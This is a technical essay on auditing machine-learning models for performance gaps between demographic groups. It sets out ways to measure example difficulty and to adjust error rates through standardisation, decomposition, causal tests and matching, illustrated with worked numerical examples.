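Viewing time reflects how much work it takes to recognize an image, and an image that takes a lot of work can still contain enough information to identify the object. In the laboratory version of the experiment, viewers who had 10 seconds were almost always right, even on the hardest images, while most models did much worse on those images than on easy ones. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes a similar contrast. Viewers saw each object for 40 or 150 milliseconds and later for as long as they liked, and they found the task very easy with unlimited time.

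The result also depends on the task. Mayo and colleagues cropped their images around the object, which removed most of the clutter. *How hard can it be?* (2017) defines the difficulty of each of its 11,540 images as the time people need to decide whether it contains a given kind of object, so a crowded background can make an image harder.

Observable conditions are easier to record, and some are available before anyone trains a model. Sentence length, for example, is a count of words or word fragments. But these conditions may explain less of the difficulty than they seem to. Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between viewing times and existing human annotations for 16 such factors, including pose and lighting, even though the images that took people longest had more difficult lighting, more occlusion and sometimes more blur. They describe the hard images as atypical in many different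 ways. An auditor who stratifies by lighting or pose alone could therefore leave large differences in difficulty within each stratum.

When labels come from splitting a scale in two, difficulty can be measured by distance to the class boundary. If $s$ is a person's score on the scale and $c$ is the cut-off, the distance is $|s - c|$, and a small distance means a hard example. With a cut-off of 0.5, someone who scores 0.52 on an anxiety questionnaire is a harder case than someone who scores 0.95. The person at 0.52 might score below the cut-off if they filled in the questionnaire again, so a small distance is also a rough sign of irreducible uncertainty. But the measure ignores the input, so a clear essay and a garbled one get the same distance if their writers have the same score.

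### How far the measures agree

Cook and colleagues compared seven measures of difficulty on text: average misclassification, loss, times forgotten, PVI, boundary distance, sentence length and item response difficulty, which comes from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models. They trained 220 classifiers, 22 for each combination of five tasks and two training sets. In four tasks, the model predicts from what people wrote about their health care whether each writer scored above the median for anxiety about seeing a doctor, numeracy, health literacy or trust in physicians. In the fifth, it detects depression from transcripts of clinical interviews.

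The measures were at most moderately correlated. On a scale where 1 means that two measures rank examples in the same order and 0 means no relation, loss had a correlation of 0.43 with item response difficulty, 0.42 with times forgotten and 0.36 with average misclassification. Boundary distance and sentence length were only weakly related to the rest. Cook and colleagues conclude that researchers can store the training loss as a proxy for scores that take more computation.

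That may be good enough for choosing training data, but it is a weak basis for sorting people's cases into strata. If two scores follow bell curves and have a rank correlation of 0.43, about 35% of examples fall in the easier half by one score and the harder half by the other, compared with 50% for unrelated scores.

Loss showed no meaningful correlation with PVI, which is odd because the two should be almost the same measure in the four questionnaire tasks. Cutting at the median makes the two labels about equally common, so the blank-input model gives each a probability of about 50%, and PVI is then about 1 minus the loss in bits. The way PVI was calculated may explain the result. Cook and colleagues describe their PVI as a difference in entropy between the two models' output probabilities. If they used the entropy of the predictions, the correct label did not affect their PVI, and we can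 learn little from their finding about PVI as Ethayarajh and colleagues define it.

Other researchers have found much closer agreement. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, compared a range of model-based scores on CIFAR-10. A single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation, and every score contributed to it about equally. They averaged most scores over 40 training runs, which removes a lot of noise. Agreement may also depend on the task. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that PVI values from different models correlated above 0.80 on a task where the text held plenty of usable information, but only at 0.40 to 0.65 on one where it held less. Cook and colleagues' tasks are probably of the second kind, since their models were right only 56% to 77% of the time on average.

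Few auditors have the resources for 40 runs. Kwok and colleagues averaged scores over five runs and split the images into an easy half and a hard half. When they repeated this with a second set of five runs, 5% to 20% of the images switched halves. Scores for hard images varied the most.

Measured difficulty also depends on the model. Changing the network's design significantly altered the difficulty of many images, and the scores of eight images were enough to tell two designs apart. Albiero and colleagues emphasise that images that were difficult for a small network also tended to produce errors in much larger networks and in networks of other designs. A pool of small models can therefore give a first ranking with little compute, but an auditor shouldn't treat its scores as properties of the images alone.

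Cook and colleagues also checked whether each measure was distributed differently across demographic groups, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. In the four questionnaire tasks, the distributions were close for sex, race and income. They differed more for people over 55 and people who had not finished high school, but each of those groups made up less than 2% of the data, which inflates the statistic.

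The interviews had no underlying scale, so Cook and colleagues replaced boundary distance with the error rate of the software that transcribed the speech. On this measure, the divergence between groups was 2.2 for sex and 2.8 for race, while no other measure exceeded 0.4 for either. Cook and colleagues call the measure biased and note that automatic transcription is known to work less well for some groups than for others. An auditor who adjusted for it would be treating the software's errors as a property of the speakers.

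Cook and colleagues then tested whether training on hard examples makes predictions less fair. For each task, they trained one set of models on examples chosen for difficulty by boundary distance and another on a random sample. The two sets differed significantly in disparate impact, the rate of positive predictions in a protected group divided by the rate in the privileged group, in only one of 27 comparisons. Cook and colleagues conclude that the choice of difficulty measure doesn't affect fairness, but their experiment doesn't show this because it selected examples by only one measure. Disparate impact also doesn't measure whether predictions are correct. They did not test whether a gap in error rates would look different under another difficulty measure, which is the question that matters for an audit.

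### Four hard examples

Even a reliable score doesn't explain why an example is hard. In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) distinguish mislabelled examples, examples from outside the range of the data, and examples that are rare but valid. They introduced eight varieties of these into datasets and tested how well 13 scoring methods found them. Most methods did well on labels changed at random and on images from an unrelated dataset. They did worse on rare but valid examples and on plausible labelling mistakes, such as a car labelled as a truck. None of the methods can identify which kind of difficulty a dataset contains.

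That matters for an audit because only some kinds of difficulty can show that the model is not at fault for a gap. The table applies the measures to four invented test cases: a clear photograph of a cat labelled "dog", a clearly written post in a dialect that is rare in the training data, a dark photograph, and a scan on which experts split evenly.

| | Mislabelled cat | Rare dialect | Dark photograph | Split experts |
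|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average misclassification, loss, times forgotten, PVI | Very hard | Usually hard | Usually hard | Moderately hard |
| Confusion score | Easy | Varies | Usually hard | Hard |
| Annotator disagreement | Easy | Depends on the annotators | Easy, given time | Hard |
| Viewing time | Hard, because viewers' answers don't match the label | Does not apply | Usually hard | Hard |
| Boundary distance, if there is a scale | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard if near the cut-off |
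| Observable conditions | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard only if severity is on record |
| Irreducible uncertainty | None | None | Only if the detail is lost | Probably high |

**The mislabelled cat** gets the worst model-based scores of the four, although it isn't difficult. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are equally common and the models give the wrong label, "dog", a probability of 1%. The loss is then 4.6 and PVI is −5.6 bits. For the scan, the models might give each answer 50%, which makes the loss 0.69 and PVI zero. The same pattern appears in real data. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random, the changed examples were the most forgotten. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' test of grammar, some of the hardest examples by PVI were also mislabelled.

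The entropy of the models' predictions doesn't depend on the recorded label, so it can expose the mistake. It is 0.08 bits for the cat and 1 bit for the scan. In *LiLAW*, Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction by comparing the probability the model gives the recorded label with the highest probability it gives any label. They class an example as hard if the model confidently predicts a different label, and as moderate if the model is unsure. They use the hard class to find mislabelled examples.

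A model that gives the right answer on a mislabeled example needs no allowance for difficulty. Label errors in the test set can produce a gap between groups by themselves. If 5% of one group's labels and 1% of another's are wrong, a model that is always right will appear to have error rates of 5% and 1%. The remedy is to correct the labels, because adjusting for difficulty would only treat the mislabeled examples as hard.

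**The post in a rare dialect** would be easy for people who speak the dialect. It is difficult only for annotators who don't, and for models because of what the developers trained them on. This explains a gap in performance but doesn't justify it. A pool of models trained on similar data would share the weakness, so using them to measure difficulty would label the post as hard and make the gap seem justified. Seedat and colleagues recommend that developers who find rare but valid examples consider collecting more of them.

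Model-based scores can also rate an example as easy when its label is wrong. In a hate-speech dataset that Ethayarajh and colleagues examined, some words common in African-American English were among the strongest signs of the label "offensive". About two thirds of the information that a model could use came from 50 potentially offensive words. A model trained on those labels would flag a harmless post that contained such a word, and if the annotators had flagged it too, the post would count as easy and correctly classified. Its loss would be low and its PVI high, and the error rate would not reflect the harm to the writer.

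**The dark photograph** is the case best suited to measuring difficulty by observable conditions. If a room was dark and people also need a long look, an auditor has some reason not to blame the model for doing worse than it does in daylight. The strength of that reason depends on what the photograph still contains. If patient viewers can recognise the object, a better model could use the same information. If the sensor recorded only black, the uncertainty is irreducible for that image and no model is at fault, though the people who chose the camera might be, particularly if it underexposes darker skin. The label "dark" can also cover photographs that differ in difficulty, as in the earlier example of face detection.

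**The scan that experts disagree on** is the strongest case for excusing a gap between groups. If well-qualified people with plenty of time can't agree on what it shows, the image may well lack the information to settle the question, and even the best possible predictor would often be wrong. But disagreement is only indirect evidence of irreducible uncertainty. Experts may see the same thing and draw the line between "mild" and "severe" in different places. They may also disagree more often about one group because they have seen fewer patients from it, in which case the disagreement reflects their training, just as the difficulty in the dialect example reflects the model's. Later evidence can help separate these explanations. If a biopsy settles each case, and a model or a specialist can predict the result from the scan much better than the panel could, then the image did contain the information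 the panel needed.

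## Reweighting error rates to a common mix of difficulty

Once an auditor has sorted the test examples into strata, the simplest adjustment is to calculate what each group's error rate would be if every group had the same mix of easy and hard examples. Demographers call this direct standardisation and have long used it to compare death rates, since a town of pensioners has a higher death rate than a town of students even if both are equally healthy for their age.

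The auditor chooses a reference mix, in which stratum $s$ has a share $r(s)$, and uses those shares to average the group's error rates:

$$\text{standardised error rate of group } g = \sum_s r(s)\, e_g(s)$$

The only difference from the raw rate is that $r(s)$ replaces the group's own share, $p_g(s)$.

The two invented examples of easy and hard cases show the effect. In the first, the equal-treatment example, the model errs on 5% of easy examples and 30% of hard ones in both groups, but 80% of group A's examples are easy and only 40% of group B's. In the second, the hidden-gap example, the two mixes are swapped and the error rates for B are 12% and 52%. With a reference mix of 60% easy examples, the rates are:

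| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment, raw rate | 10% | 20% |
| Equal treatment, standardised rate | 15% | 15% |
| Hidden gap, raw rate | 20% | 20% |
| Hidden gap, standardised rate | 15% | 28% |

An auditor can get the same figures by giving each example a weight of $r(s)/p_g(s)$. In the equal-treatment example, each of A's easy examples gets a weight of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and each hard one gets a weight of 0.4/0.2, or 2. A's 40 errors on easy examples then count as 30 and its 60 errors on hard ones count as 120, for a total of 150 errors per 1,000 examples. The same weights work for any measure that averages over all examples, such as the loss. For a false negative rate, the shares should cover only actual positives, because the rate is calculated only from them.

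Difficulty may depend on many features at once. A standard model of deaths in English hospitals, for example, distinguishes over 5,000 combinations of diagnosis, age and other characteristics, and no hospital has patients in all of them. In *Direct risk standardisation*, Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013) therefore predicted each patient's risk of death from all the features together and standardised across bands of predicted risk. On 6 million admissions to 146 hospitals, using ten bands ranked the hospitals almost exactly as using 25 did. Two of the eight hospitals that looked worst under conventional direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under this method. An auditor can likewise combine many features into one difficulty score and divide it into about ten bands.

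### A check against known answers

Benchmarks can test this kind of reweighting because researchers can directly measure the score it is meant to estimate. Benchmark makers often add harder examples as models improve, so a lower score may reflect only the harder mix. In *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) made harder versions of three image collections. They measured each image's difficulty by the average error of an existing pool of models and sorted the images into five bins. They then trained networks on the harder versions, measured accuracy in each bin, and averaged the accuracies, weighting each bin by its share of the original collection.

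One simple network had 26.6% accuracy on a harder version of CIFAR-10. Reweighting the results to the original mix of difficulty gave an estimate of 33.6%, compared with 33.8% when the network was tested on that mix directly. Across two of the three methods of making a dataset harder, all twelve estimates were within 0.8 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

In the third way, the researchers also forced the added hard images to include equal numbers from each class, such as shirts and boots. The estimates were then up to 3.8 points off, because the rebalancing had changed the kinds of images in each bin. Reweighting assumes that the examples in a bin are typical of that difficulty level in the population of interest. If an auditor collects a group's hard cases from one unusual clinic, giving those cases more weight also gives more weight to whatever is unusual about the clinic.

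### Observed and expected errors

Indirect standardisation applies standard error rates to the group's own mix, where direct standardisation applies the group's error rates to a standard mix. This gives the number of errors to expect if the model did as well on the group as it does on the standard. The auditor then divides the observed errors by the expected ones:

$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}} = \frac{\sum_s p_g(s)\, e_g(s)}{\sum_s p_g(s)\, \bar e(s)}$$

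where $\bar e(s)$ is the standard error rate in stratum $s$. In the hidden-gap example, suppose group A's rates are the standard. Group B's 800 easy and 200 hard examples should then produce 40 + 60 = 100 errors. The model makes 200, so the ratio is 2.

Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, start their history of direct and indirect standardisation with a paper that the actuary Neison read in London in January 1844. A month earlier, Chadwick had proposed comparing districts by the average age of the people who died there. Neison objected that no two districts had the same age distribution, and apparently worked out both methods over Christmas. In 1851 Neison used the indirect method to study heavy drinkers and found 357 deaths, compared with the 110 expected from the general population's death rates.

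The Danish statistician Westergaard showed in 1882 how much the choice of strata can change a comparison. In his data, 341 doctors died between 1815 and 1870. National death rates at each age predicted 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors spent about 80% of the years in the data in Copenhagen or provincial towns, where death rates were higher. With separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and doctors looked healthier than their neighbours. Westergaard advised statisticians to keep dividing the data until the result stopped changing. An auditor can do the same. If adding image quality to disease severity changes the adjusted error rates, adjusting for severity alone was not enough.

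The indirect method needs only a group's total errors and its difficulty mix, so it helps when a group is too small to give reliable error rates for each stratum. But the ratios of different groups are not strictly comparable, because each ratio uses a different mix. Nicholl and colleagues give the example of two hospitals where 80% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk patients die, compared with 90% and 10% nationally. High-risk patients make up 40% of admissions at one hospital and 30% at the other, so the hospitals' ratios are 1.05 and 1.12, even though their death rates are the same at each risk level.

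The same thing can happen in an audit of three or more groups if the standard is their pooled error rate. Two groups that the model treats identically can then get different ratios because of how it treats a third. Keiding and Clayton report that the statistician Yule called the indirect method "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

Indirect standardisation remains in official use. *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) gives the ratio of observed to expected deaths for hospital trusts in England. An earlier notice, Wired-Gov's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) is updated* (2019), tells readers to compare a trust with the national baseline and not to compare or rank trusts by their ratios. An auditor can likewise use the indirect method to check whether one group does worse than a benchmark, but direct standardisation is safer for comparing several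 groups with one another.

### Splitting a gap into a mix part and a rate part

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a formula that splits the difference between two crude rates into a part due to the groups' composition and a part due to the rates within each category. For an audit, it reads:

$$e_B - e_A = \underbrace{\sum_s \big(p_B(s)-p_A(s)\big)\,\frac{e_A(s)+e_B(s)}{2}}_{\text{mix part}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \frac{p_A(s)+p_B(s)}{2}\,\big(e_B(s)-e_A(s)\big)}_{\text{rate part}}$$

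In the hidden-gap example, the average of the two groups' error rates is 8.5% on easy examples and 41% on hard ones. Group B's share of easy examples is 40 points higher than A's, and its share of hard ones is 40 points lower, so the mix part is 0.4 × 8.5 − 0.4 × 41, or −13 points. The average mix is 60% easy, and the model's error rate is higher for B than for A by 7 points on easy examples and 22 points on hard ones, so the rate part is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 22, or +13 points. The two parts cancel, so the raw rates are equal. In the equal-treatment example, the mix part is +10 points and the rate part is zero.

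The rate part equals the gap between the two standardised rates when the reference is the average of the groups' mixes (here 28% minus 15%). *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) explains that Kitagawa also had a three-part version, in which the third part is an interaction between differences in mix and differences in rates. With group A as the starting point in the hidden-gap example, the mix part is −10, the rate part is +16 and the interaction is −6. The interaction is negative because B has fewer of the hard examples on which the model treats it worst. The two-part formula splits the interaction equally between the mix and rate parts.

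Economists use a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that it gives the same result as Kitagawa's formula when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables are categories and the regression is linear. Right and wrong answers sorted into strata meet the first two conditions, and a linear regression can be fitted to them. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition can also handle difficulty as a continuous score. Kitagawa's formula uses only each group's shares and rates, so an outsider can apply it to a published table without individual records. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends this kind of analysis to any number of factors and populations.

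Oaxaca interpreted the part of the wage gap that workers' characteristics did not explain as discrimination. An auditor should be more cautious about the rate part, because it includes every difference between the groups that the strata fail to capture. For example, Westergaard's doctors appeared to die at a higher rate than other people until the strata included where they lived.

### Choosing the reference mix

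The choice of reference mix can determine which group appears worse off. Suppose a model errs on 5% of group A's easy examples and 40% of its hard ones, and on 10% of group B's easy examples and 30% of its hard ones.

| Reference mix | Group A | Group B | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% easy | 12% | 14% | 2 points worse |
| Two thirds easy | 16.7% | 16.7% | No gap |
| 20% easy | 33% | 26% | 7 points better |

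The model does worse for B on easy examples and better on hard ones, and no single figure can show both. Keiding and Clayton quote Kitagawa's warning that "no single summary statistic can be a substitute" for comparing the specific rates.

If the model does worse for B in every stratum, no reference mix can reverse the result, but the choice of reference still affects the size of the gap. In the hidden-gap example, the gap is 10 points with B's mix as the reference and 16 points with A's. Across all possible references, it ranges from 7 points when every example is easy to 22 points when every example is hard.

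Officials used to adjust American death rates to the age structure of the 1940 population and later switched to that of the 2000 population, which was older. According to *Modeling of the Temporal Patterns of Fluoxetine Prescriptions and Suicide Rates*, the switch produced substantially higher adjusted rates and narrowed the differences between races, though the deaths were the same. *Age standardisation*, a paper about monitoring the health of New Zealand's indigenous population, notes that people generally consider the choice of standard arbitrary even though it can affect the results.

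If the auditor knows what mix of cases the model will be used on, that mix is the natural reference. The pooled mix of the test set is a common alternative, but it mostly reflects the largest group. A simple average of the groups' mixes counts each group equally. It is best to choose the mix before seeing the results and to publish the error rates for each stratum, so that readers can reweight the rates to a different mix.

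### Extra credit for hard examples

Mishra and Arunkumar (2021) weight examples by difficulty for a different purpose in *How Robust are Model Rankings*. They want leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared test set, to give more credit for hard examples. One of their scores gives more weight to examples that simple models often get wrong, and another to examples that differ from the training data. Of the ten models they tested on judging whether film reviews are positive, eight changed rank under the first score and nine under the second.

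Most scores also fell, which Mishra and Arunkumar take as evidence that ordinary accuracy overstates what models can do. But some of their schemes subtract as much for a wrong answer as they add for a right one, and this penalty causes part of the fall in those schemes. A model that gets 80% of its answers right would score 60 under such a scheme even if every example had the same weight.

Extra credit for hard examples makes sense on a leaderboard, where every model is tested on the same examples, but it doesn't correct a comparison between groups whose examples differ. Suppose an auditor counts every hard example three times in the equal-treatment example. Group A then has 220 errors out of 1,400, or 15.7%, and group B has 560 out of 2,200, or 25.5%. The gap is still about ten points, because 57% of A's weighted examples are easy and only 18% of B's are. To remove the effect of the mix,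 the auditor has to give a hard example from group A more weight than one from group B.

### Which variable to hold equal

All of these calculations take the strata as given. Pfohl and colleagues ask whether an auditor should control for the model's inputs, the true label or the model's score. The reason the groups differ determines which of these variables explains a performance gap, meaning that the gap disappears once the variable is held equal across groups.

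Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to describe why groups might differ. The inputs may cause the outcome, as when smoking leads to lung disease, or the outcome may cause the inputs, as when pneumonia produces shadows on an X-ray. In their graphs, groups differ because some unobserved factor is more common in one group than in another, not because group membership is itself a cause.

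| Setting | Direction | What differs between groups | What explains the gap if the model doesn't use the group | What explains it for the best possible model that uses the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs cause outcome | How common each input is | Inputs | Inputs or score |
| Outcome shift | Inputs cause outcome | How often the outcome follows the same inputs | None of the three | Score |
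| Complex causal shift | Inputs cause outcome | Both of these | None of the three | Score |
| Label shift | Outcome causes inputs | Base rate | Label | Score |
| Presentation shift | Outcome causes inputs | What the same outcome looks like | None of the three | Score |
| Complex anticausal shift | Outcome causes inputs | Both of these | None of the three | Score |

Under covariate shift, people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in every group, and a model that doesn't use the group gives them the same score, so they have the same chance of an error. Under label shift, people with the same disease produce the same distribution of X-rays in every group, so such a model gives them the same distribution of scores. The best possible model of each person's risk that uses both the inputs and the group is calibrated in every group, so people with equal scores have equal chances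 of an error. Under covariate shift, the score also explains the gap for the best possible model that doesn't use the group. For an imperfect model that uses the group, the graphs don't guarantee that the inputs, the outcome or the score will explain the gap.

To test a variable $V$, Pfohl and colleagues compare a group's actual performance with that of the whole test population, reweighted to have the group's distribution of $V$:

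$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A=a] - M_a, \qquad M_a = \frac{\sum_i P(A=a \mid V_i)\, m_i}{\sum_i P(A=a \mid V_i)}$$

Here $m_i$ measures performance on example $i$, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the sums run over the whole test set. The weight is the probability that an example with that value of $V$ comes from group $a$. A separate classifier can estimate this probability. If $V$ explains the gap, $T_a$ should differ from zero only by chance.

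In the hidden-gap example, let $V$ be the difficulty stratum. Group B has two thirds of all easy examples and a quarter of all hard ones, so each easy example gets a weight of 2/3 and each hard one a weight of 1/4. The 116 errors on easy examples then count as 77 and the 284 errors on hard ones as 71. The weighted total is 148 errors in 1,000 examples, so $M_B$ is 14.8%. B's raw error rate is 20%, so $T_B$ is 5.2 points, and difficulty doesn't explain the performance difference.

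This is a form of indirect standardisation, since 148 is the number of errors that the pooled rates predict for B. The statistic is much smaller than the 13-point rate part because the pooled population includes B's own examples, so B is partly compared with itself. This effect grows with a group's share of the test set. An auditor should therefore use $T_a$ to test whether a variable explains a gap, not to measure how large the remaining gap is. $T_a$ is more stable than direct standardisation because its weights always lie between 0 and 1, whereas the weights in direct standardisation can become very large.

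Pfohl and colleagues checked their predictions on simulated data with two groups and one input, training models on 50,000 examples in each setting and testing them on 20,000. The results generally matched the table. For models that didn't use the group, controlling for the inputs explained differences in loss only under covariate shift, except when the groups' inputs hardly overlapped. Then it explained the differences whatever their cause, because the weights are close to 1 for the group's own members and close to 0 for everyone else, so the test compares the group with itself and $T_a$ has to be near zero.

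They also used census data from California to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year and whether a person with a low income had public health insurance. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data, but the test can help rule some graphs out. For income, the inputs explained a good deal of the differences between racial and ethnic groups, and adding a person's group to the inputs improved predictions only slightly. For insurance, the inputs generally didn't explain the differences, and adding the group improved predictions for nearly every group. Covariate shift is therefore a poor description of the insurance data.

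The income data also had a category called "Other", with under 1% of the people. A given score meant a different chance of a high income in this category than in the other groups. Adding group membership to the model's inputs didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted "Other" poorly because so few examples came from it.

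A bad model can pass these tests. Under covariate shift, any model that doesn't use the group passes a control for the inputs, however inaccurate it is. For example, if a model fails on posts in a rare dialect regardless of who writes them, comparing posts with the same wording removes the gap between groups, even though better training data would have prevented that gap. The bank that scores applicants by postcode alone would likewise pass a control for the score, because its scores mean the same thing for both groups. Pfohl and colleagues leave it to future work to separate errors due to a poor model from errors that even the best model would make.

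The tests also assume that the data represent the people the model will serve. If a person's chance of being in the data depends only on the inputs and the group, the best model that uses both remains calibrated for the full population. If that chance depends on the outcome and the group together, for instance when clinics record a disease more readily in one group, even that model can be miscalibrated, and the recorded data alone would not reveal it.

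### Comparing groups on the cases they share

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, let the data determine the reference mix. They wanted to explain why a model does worse in a new place than where its developers trained it, but the method also works for two groups. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the shares of each group's cases that have features $x$, the shared distribution is proportional to

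$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The common mix consists mostly of the kinds of cases that are frequent in both groups and includes almost none that are rare in either. To reweight each group to this mix, the auditor trains a classifier on equal numbers of cases from each group to predict which group a case comes from, then weights each case by the predicted probability that it belongs to the other group.

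The gap is then the sum of three parts. The first is the change in A's error rate from its own cases to the shared ones, the second is B's error rate minus A's on the shared cases, and the third is the change in B's error rate from the shared cases to its own. In the hidden-gap example, the shared mix is 64% easy, and the standardised error rates are 14% for A and 26.4% for B. The three parts are −6, +12.4 and −6.4 points. The first and third add up to −12.4, so the split is close to Kitagawa's −13 and +13.

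Cai and colleagues trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job, and tested it in Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Differences in who lived in the two states accounted for 0.8 and 1.4 points of the drop, and 6.3 points remained among comparable people. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to be better educated. When they added education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The gap among apparently comparable people therefore came largely from a missing variable, and an auditor who finds a large gap on shared cases should look for one.

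The method handles only two groups at a time and needs them to have some cases in common. Pfohl and colleagues applied it to their simulations and got largely the same results as with their own test. Unlike that test, it gives little weight to cases that are common in only one group. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained the employment model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on everyone. Accuracy fell by 17.4 points, of which 17.2 were in the third part, which reflects cases that were rare or absent in training. In an audit, errors on a disease that almost only group B gets would also fall mostly into that part, so an auditor who reported only the gap on shared cases would leave most of them out.

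## Comparing matched cases across groups

Unlike standardisation, which compares averages over strata, matching compares individual cases. For each example from one group, the auditor looks for a similar example from the other and then compares the model's errors on the two matched sets. Statisticians developed matching for studies in which researchers could not assign treatments at random. In an audit, group membership takes the place of the treatment, and the auditor matches on traits such as age, disease severity or a difficulty score.

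### How to find comparable cases

Exact matching pairs cases that agree on every chosen trait. In the hidden-gap example, group A has 400 easy and 600 hard examples, and group B has 800 easy and 200 hard ones, so an auditor can form 400 easy pairs and 200 hard pairs. The model errs on 80 of A's 600 matched examples (13.3%) and 152 of B's (25.3%). This is a gap of 12 points, although the raw error rates were equal. Matching leaves out 400 easy examples from B and 400 hard examples from A.

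The auditor can also match with replacement, which lets one example appear in several pairs. Every example from B can then be matched to one from A, which gives a gap of 10 points. Matching every example from A to one from B gives a gap of 16 points. Standardisation gives the same two gaps when the reference is B's mix and A's mix, respectively, so choosing a matching rule also means choosing a reference mix, though less visibly.

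Exact matches become scarce when cases are matched on many traits or on a continuous one. Nearest-neighbour matching uses the most similar case instead, or the *k* most similar. It assumes that the remaining differences don't matter, and the auditor has to decide how to weigh, say, a one-year difference in age against a one-second difference in audio length. Most versions set a maximum distance between matched cases, called a caliper. A tighter caliper gives closer matches but discards more cases.

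Propensity matching reduces all the traits to one number, the estimated probability that a case with those traits belongs to group B. The auditor trains a classifier to predict the group and pairs cases from the two groups with nearly equal scores. Paired cases can still differ a lot. A young man with a short recording and an older woman with a long one may have the same score. Matching should make the distributions of traits similar across the two groups, but only if the classifier is good, so the auditor has to check the balance afterwards and redo the match if it is poor. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues point out in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (2024) that there is no standard threshold for acceptable balance. It is safer to settle the match before looking at any error rates, because otherwise the auditor could stop at whichever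 match gives the result they want.

All of these methods assume that cases with the same recorded traits are equally difficult, which fails if the recorded trait is a noisy measure of the real one. In the earlier example, students' test scores equal knowledge plus luck, and average knowledge is 1 in one group and 4 in the other. If an auditor pairs two students who both scored 2, the best estimate of knowledge is 1.3 for the student from the first group, who was probably lucky, and 3 for the student from the second, who was probably unlucky. Matching on scores therefore leaves most of the difference in average knowledge between the groups. Matching on a difficulty score from a few training runs can fail in the same way.

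Test-set resampling matches whole groups rather than pairing individual cases. The auditor draws cases at random from each group, with replacement, drawing some kinds more often so that the groups match on the chosen traits. In the long run this gives the same result as weighting each case, with some extra random noise. Because the output is an ordinary test set, the auditor can calculate any measure on it. However, resampling uses some cases several times and leaves others out, and a group with few hard cases will contribute the same few repeatedly.

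Regression keeps every case and describes the errors with a formula. In the simplest version,

$$\text{error}_i = \alpha + \beta\, g_i + \gamma\, d_i + \text{noise}$$

where $\text{error}_i$ is 1 if the model gets example $i$ wrong and 0 if not, $g_i$ is 1 for group B and 0 for group A, and $d_i$ is 1 for a hard example and 0 for an easy one. The group term $\beta$ is the gap at equal difficulty. In the hidden-gap example it comes to 12.4 points, the same as the gap on the shared mix in Cai and colleagues' method, because with two groups of equal size the regression gives the strata the same weights.

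This version uses the same gap for easy and hard examples, but the actual gap is 7 points for easy ones and 22 for hard ones. Adding a term for the product of $g_i$ and $d_i$ recovers both figures. However, whether the gap varies with difficulty depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Logistic regression uses odds, the chance of an error divided by the chance of a right answer. Group B's odds of an error are 2.6 times A's on easy examples and 2.5 times A's on hard ones, so a logistic regression would give nearly the same gap for both.

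Regression can also estimate a difference between groups where there are no comparable cases. If all of the most difficult examples came from group B, matching would drop them for lack of partners in group A, and the auditor could at least see that they were missing. A regression on a continuous difficulty score would instead extend A's fitted line into a range where A has no cases.

### Fairness criteria on matched groups

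The COMPAS dispute was about the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity when base rates differ. Predictive parity requires that flagged people be equally likely to be true positives in every group. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that if equalized odds is weakened to require only equal false negative rates, it is compatible with predictive parity at any base rates, but the false positive rates may then have to differ a lot.

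The philosopher Fabian Beigang argues for modifying both criteria through matching, so that they apply to groups whose members are alike in the relevant respects. On such groups, Beigang argues, the criteria no longer conflict. The argument appears in a doctoral thesis, *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, and an article, *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria* (both 2023).

In the earlier example of groups 1 and 2, the rule flags people at 60% risk, who make up half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2. Everyone else is at 20% risk. Matching on risk gives 500 pairs at 20% and 200 pairs at 60%.

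| | Group 1, everyone | Group 2, everyone | Group 1, matched | Group 2, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 700 | 700 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% | 31% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% | 17% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% | 45% | 45% |
| Share of flagged people who are positive | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Before matching, the rule meets predictive parity and fails equalized odds. Afterwards it meets both.

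But the example matches on true risk, which nobody can observe. A real auditor has to match on recorded traits. If these don't account for the whole difference in base rates, the matched groups will still have unequal base rates and the conflict will remain, though it may be milder.

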